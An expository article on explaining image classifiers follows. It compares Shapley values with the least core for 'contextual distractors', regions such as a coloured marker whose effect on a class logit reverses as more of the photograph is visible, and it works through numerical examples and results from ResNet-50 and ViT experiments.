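Moving an object to new backgrounds shows its effect in a few complete scenes. Researchers can also keep the original photograph and vary how much of it is visible. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera used this method in *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) to measure the effect of a coloured marker. The marker raised the score for "cat" when the visible part of the photograph gave little evidence of a cat, and lowered it when the evidence was strong. They argue that Shapley values hide this reversal and that the least core, another rule from game theory, reflects it better.

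### Cats with a marker that suggests a dog

A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) were trained to tell dogs, cats and birds apart. A red marker appeared in all of the dog photographs, 30% of the cat photographs and none of the bird photographs. The marker therefore suggests a dog, but it also makes a bird unlikely, which may be why it can support a "cat" prediction when little else is visible.

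They divided each marked cat photograph into an 8 × 8 grid and treated the patches that overlap the marker as one region. For each photograph, they revealed 2,000 random selections of the other patches and measured how much adding the marker's patches changed the cat logit. A context is *strong* if the visible patches produce a high cat logit without the marker, and *weak* if they produce a low one.

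| | Change in the weakest fifth of contexts | Change in the strongest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +0.351 | −0.373 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.917 | −1.331 |

The marker's pixels are the same in every context, but their marginal contribution changes sign, so the marker interacts with its surroundings.

These averages do not show how common the reversal is, because they come from 100 photographs per network that were chosen because they showed it. A second paper, *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026), repeated the ResNet-50 test on 100 correctly classified cat photographs without this selection. With the rest of the photograph fully visible, adding the marker's patches lowered the cat logit in 74 of them. Some of this effect may come from other pixels in those patches. Adding only the marker to unmarked cat photographs would be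 a cleaner test.

Nagarajan and colleagues call such a region a *contextual distractor*. If $N$ is the full set of regions and $C$ is everything except region $D$, then $D$ is a contextual distractor when

$$v(N) - v(C) \le -\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. In words, adding the region to the rest of the image lowers the logit of the class by at least $\gamma$. The left side is the region's occlusion score, so two runs of the network are enough to identify a contextual distractor. The definition does not require a reversal, and a region that subtracts 1 in every context also qualifies. Kera and colleagues use a broader definition that requires harm in at least one context, not necessarily the full image.

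### Averaging over contexts

In the random orders behind Shapley values, a region is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so its score is the plain average of its mean contributions to contexts of each size. Suppose an image has three regions and the network gives these outputs:

| Other regions visible | Output without the region | Output with the region | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
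| None | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Either one | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The region's Shapley value is $(2 + 0 - 1)/3 = 1/3$, although the region lowers the output for the full image by 1. This average is correct, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the region supports the label in this image. A region that always adds 1/3 would get the same score, as would one with the same contributions in reverse order (−1, 0 and +2).

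The sign also depends on the weight given to each context size. With weights of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each, the average would be −1/6. Shapley values use equal weights because only these make the scores add up to the total change in output for every model. This requirement is sensible for dividing credit, but it does not make small contexts as relevant as large ones to someone asking about the full image.

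### Limiting how much any group is underpaid

The *least core* divides credit by a different principle. Suppose a group of regions produces an output of 6 on its own but its members receive only 4.5 in credit. The group is then underpaid by 1.5. The least core contains every allocation that adds up to the full output and makes the largest underpayment as small as possible. Formally, it finds the smallest slack $\varepsilon$ for which some allocation $x$ satisfies

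$$x(N) = v(N), \qquad x(S) \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every group } S$$

where $x(S)$ is the total credit of the group and the output for an empty image is set to zero. With $\varepsilon^*$ as that smallest slack, the limit on a distractor's credit follows in one line:

$$x(D) = v(N) - x(C) \le v(N) - v(C) + \varepsilon^*$$

In the example, the region's credit is at most $-1 + \varepsilon^*$. This bound does not ensure a low score, because the slack $\varepsilon^*$ can be large. The region also counts as a group and produces an output of 2 by itself, so its credit must be at least $2 - \varepsilon^*$. Both conditions can hold only if $\varepsilon^*$ is at least 1.5. A slack of 1.5 is enough, with credits of 0.5 for the region and 2.25 for each of the others. The least core therefore gives the region 0.5, which is more than its Shapley value and still has the wrong sign for the full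 image.

More generally, the limit is at least the midpoint between the region's contribution alone and its contribution to the full image. The proof by Nagarajan and colleagues that Shapley values give a distractor more credit applies only if the distractor's Shapley value exceeds this limit. Its contribution therefore has to stay high for most context sizes and drop only in the largest contexts. If it falls by the same amount with each added region, the Shapley value equals the midpoint and the proof doesn't apply.

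Such a steady fall occurs when regions interact only in pairs. *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (Delbianco and Tohmé, 2026) proves that the Shapley value is then in the least core. It equals the *nucleolus*, the allocation that minimizes the largest shortfall in credit, then the second largest, and so on. The two can differ only if three or more regions interact jointly.

Kera and colleagues give an example with a late drop. Four useful regions add 6, 8, 12 and 14 to the output, and two distractors add 5 each. A bonus of 60 applies if all four useful regions are visible without either distractor. The table shows the Shapley values and three allocations from the least core, all with a slack of 30.

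| Region | Shapley | Solver's first answer | Smallest sum of squares | Nucleolus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| First distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Second distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

Here the least core detects harm that Shapley values miss. Covering one distractor at a time would also miss it, because the other still cancels the bonus, so each has an occlusion score of +5. Covering both together reveals their joint effect of −50, but only if someone thinks to group them.

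The table also shows that the least core is not unique. The two distractors play identical roles, yet the solver's first answer gives one +5 and the other −25. The allocation with the smallest sum of squares gives them equal credit but removes the differences between the useful regions. Delbianco and Tohmé suggest reporting the range of credit that each feature can receive. For either distractor, this range is −25 to 5, which shows that the least core alone does not determine the sign of its credit.

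### How the marker scored

On the photographs selected for the reversal, Nagarajan and colleagues compared the average credit per marker patch under Shapley values and the least core. For ResNet-50, the average was 0.220 with Shapley values and 0.041 with the least core. For the vision transformer, it was 0.419 with Shapley values and −0.221 with the least core.

The unselected photographs provide a better test. The marker lowered the cat logit in 74 of the 100 images, and the least core gave it negative credit in 57 of those, while Shapley values did so in 28. In the other 26 images, the least core gave it negative credit in 10 and Shapley values in 3. The sign of the credit therefore matched the marker's effect on the full image in 73 of 100 cases for the least core and 51 for Shapley values. This is an improvement, but the occlusion score matches in all 100 by definition and needs two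 runs of the network per image instead of thousands.

Averaging the marker's contribution differently can also reduce its credit. In another test on the selected photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues made each other patch visible with a fixed probability and averaged the marker's contribution. The table shows this average minus the marker's least-core credit.

| Probability that each other patch is visible | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
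|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.457 | 0.243 | 0.091 | −0.030 | −0.145 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.742 | 1.208 | 0.610 | 0.132 | −0.093 |

The least-core credit is the same across each row, so the marker's average contribution falls as more of the photograph becomes visible. For ResNet-50, an average with about two thirds of the patches visible gives almost the same credit as the least core. Favouring large contexts can hide a region's support in small ones, as Nagarajan and colleagues object, but any single score must lose some of this information.

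### What sampling leaves out

The least core has a condition for every group of regions, and 64 patches form about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ groups. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) describes the calculation as intractable in general. Even with 16 features, half of Kera and colleagues' attempts to compute the nucleolus ran for more than an hour, and the others averaged 36 minutes. Their approximation took about five seconds and gives a unique answer close to the nucleolus. But using it with the full set of conditions still requires the model's output for every group, which is impossible with 64 patches.

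For the marker photographs, the researchers sampled 6,400 groups of patches, including each patch with probability one half, and added the empty and full images. The proof that a distractor's credit is limited relies on one group, the full image without the distractor. The chance that the sample contains this group is about one in three quadrillion, so the proof does not apply to the scores they calculated. The observed differences from Shapley values may still be real, but they need another explanation. Adding the missing group would take only one more run of the network per image.

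Sampling can also hide harmful regions. Kera and colleagues tested this on artificial examples with known distractors, using *average precision*, which is 1 if all the distractors rank below everything else. With every group included, the least core scored 1.00 with either the sum-of-squares rule or their approximation. With a random tenth of the groups, the scores fell to 0.88 and 0.86, while useful players remained easy to identify, at 0.98. Shapley values did worse, falling from 0.79 to 0.55. In a harder example with 14 players, the distractors cancelled a bonus that required all 12 useful players. Sampling a tenth of the groups reduced the least core's score from 1.00 to 0.11. The main reason to use the least core is to find harm that appears only in rare contexts, and a random sample is most likely to miss that harm.

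The least core has no clear advantage as a general ranking method either. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 12 tabular datasets in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, adding features in order of their scores and measuring how quickly the output rose. The least core beat the best of ten Shapley-type averages on six datasets and lost to it on the other six.

### Fire on a stove and a flag on a pole

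Nagarajan and colleagues also looked for contextual distractors in ordinary photographs. They started with *Salient ImageNet* (2021), a dataset that marks visual features of ImageNet classes as part of the object or as spurious. They took features that most annotators had judged not to be part of the main object, located them with two other networks, and divided each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. They kept a region only if its average contribution was positive in weak contexts and negative in strong ones, and if its contribution had that sign in at least 60% of the contexts in each group. This left 354 regions for ResNet-50 and 108 for the vision transformer, all from correctly classified photographs.

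The comparison group contained up to 200 randomly placed regions per network that affected the output but did not show the reversal. The table gives the average total credit per region.

| | Shapley | Least core | Gap | Share with higher Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, selected regions | 2.338 | 1.262 | 1.076 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, random regions | 0.614 | 0.838 | −0.224 | 33.1% |
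| ViT-B/16, selected regions | 2.177 | 1.645 | 0.532 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, random regions | 1.810 | 1.959 | −0.149 | 40.5% |

The random regions show that Shapley values do not simply give more credit to every region that matters. But the random regions also differ from the selected ones in other ways. For instance, a random region may fall on the object itself, while the selected regions are features that people had judged to be separate from it. A better comparison would be spurious features without a reversal, located by the same procedure. The results describe only the selected regions, as Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge, so they do not show how common such regions are in ImageNet.

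On average, the least core still gives the selected regions substantial positive credit, and for ResNet-50 it even gives them more than it gives the random regions. A heatmap based on the least core would therefore usually show the selected regions as evidence for the class, though in a paler colour.

The two illustrations have the same problem. In a photograph of a stove, adding the fire to a strong context lowered the stove logit from 9.00 to 7.80, yet Shapley values gave the fire 3.60 and the least core gave it 0.85. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05, yet the flag scored 3.76 and 1.77, respectively. Both methods give positive credit to a region that lowers the logit in the context shown. That credit may be justified, because both regions helped in weaker contexts, but readers cannot see the harm from either score.

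A lower stove logit also does not prove that the fire made "stove" less likely. The logits of competing classes may have fallen just as much, which is why Setpal and Liu compare classes. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), an earlier paper that Kera co-wrote, avoids the problem by scoring the log-odds of the class. The choice of output to explain also affects heatmaps. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Walter, Vreeken and Fischer report that comparing attributions across classes, instead of explaining one logit, improved the benchmark scores of 18 methods by up to a factor of two. Repeating the stove and flagpole tests with log-odds would show whether the reversals remain.

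### Plotting contribution against context

A plot that Nagarajan and colleagues use to select and illustrate their examples shows the reversal most clearly. Each point is one partly visible version of the photograph. The horizontal axis shows the class logit without the region, and the vertical axis shows how much adding the region changes it. If the region does not interact with its surroundings, all the points lie at the same height. For the marker, the points fall from above zero to below zero as the context gets stronger.

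The plot can also connect two meanings of "harmful feature". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to trigger a class without the object. The paper reports 322 such features in 233 ImageNet classes. For example, networks labelled pictures of bird feeders without birds as "hummingbird". A feature that is harmful in this sense would have a large positive contribution in weak contexts, while a contextual distractor has a negative contribution in the full image. The plot would show whether a feature does both.

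However, the plot can exaggerate the reversal because the logit without the region appears on both axes. Suppose two contexts contain equal evidence of a cat, but quirks of the masking give them logits of 4 and 6, and adding the marker brings both to 5. The marker then seems to help in a weak context and hurt in a strong one, even though the two contexts are equally strong. Selecting photographs by this pattern makes the problem worse. Reporting how many random regions pass the same selection test would show how often this happens.

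Other evidence suggests that the marker's reversal isn't entirely due to this artifact. The marker's average contribution also fell when the researchers varied the number of visible patches instead of sorting contexts by their logits, and the marker lowered the cat logit in most of the unselected full photographs.

Each plot covers one region and one class, so someone must suspect the marker before making the plot, while a heatmap scores every region at once. An option that takes less computation is to report each region's contribution in a blank surround and its contribution to the full image. In the three-region example, these are +2 and −1, and their difference of −3 is the interaction $I$. Reporting both would show the reversal, which the scores of 1/3 and 1/2 do not, but it could miss changes that occur only in partly visible images.
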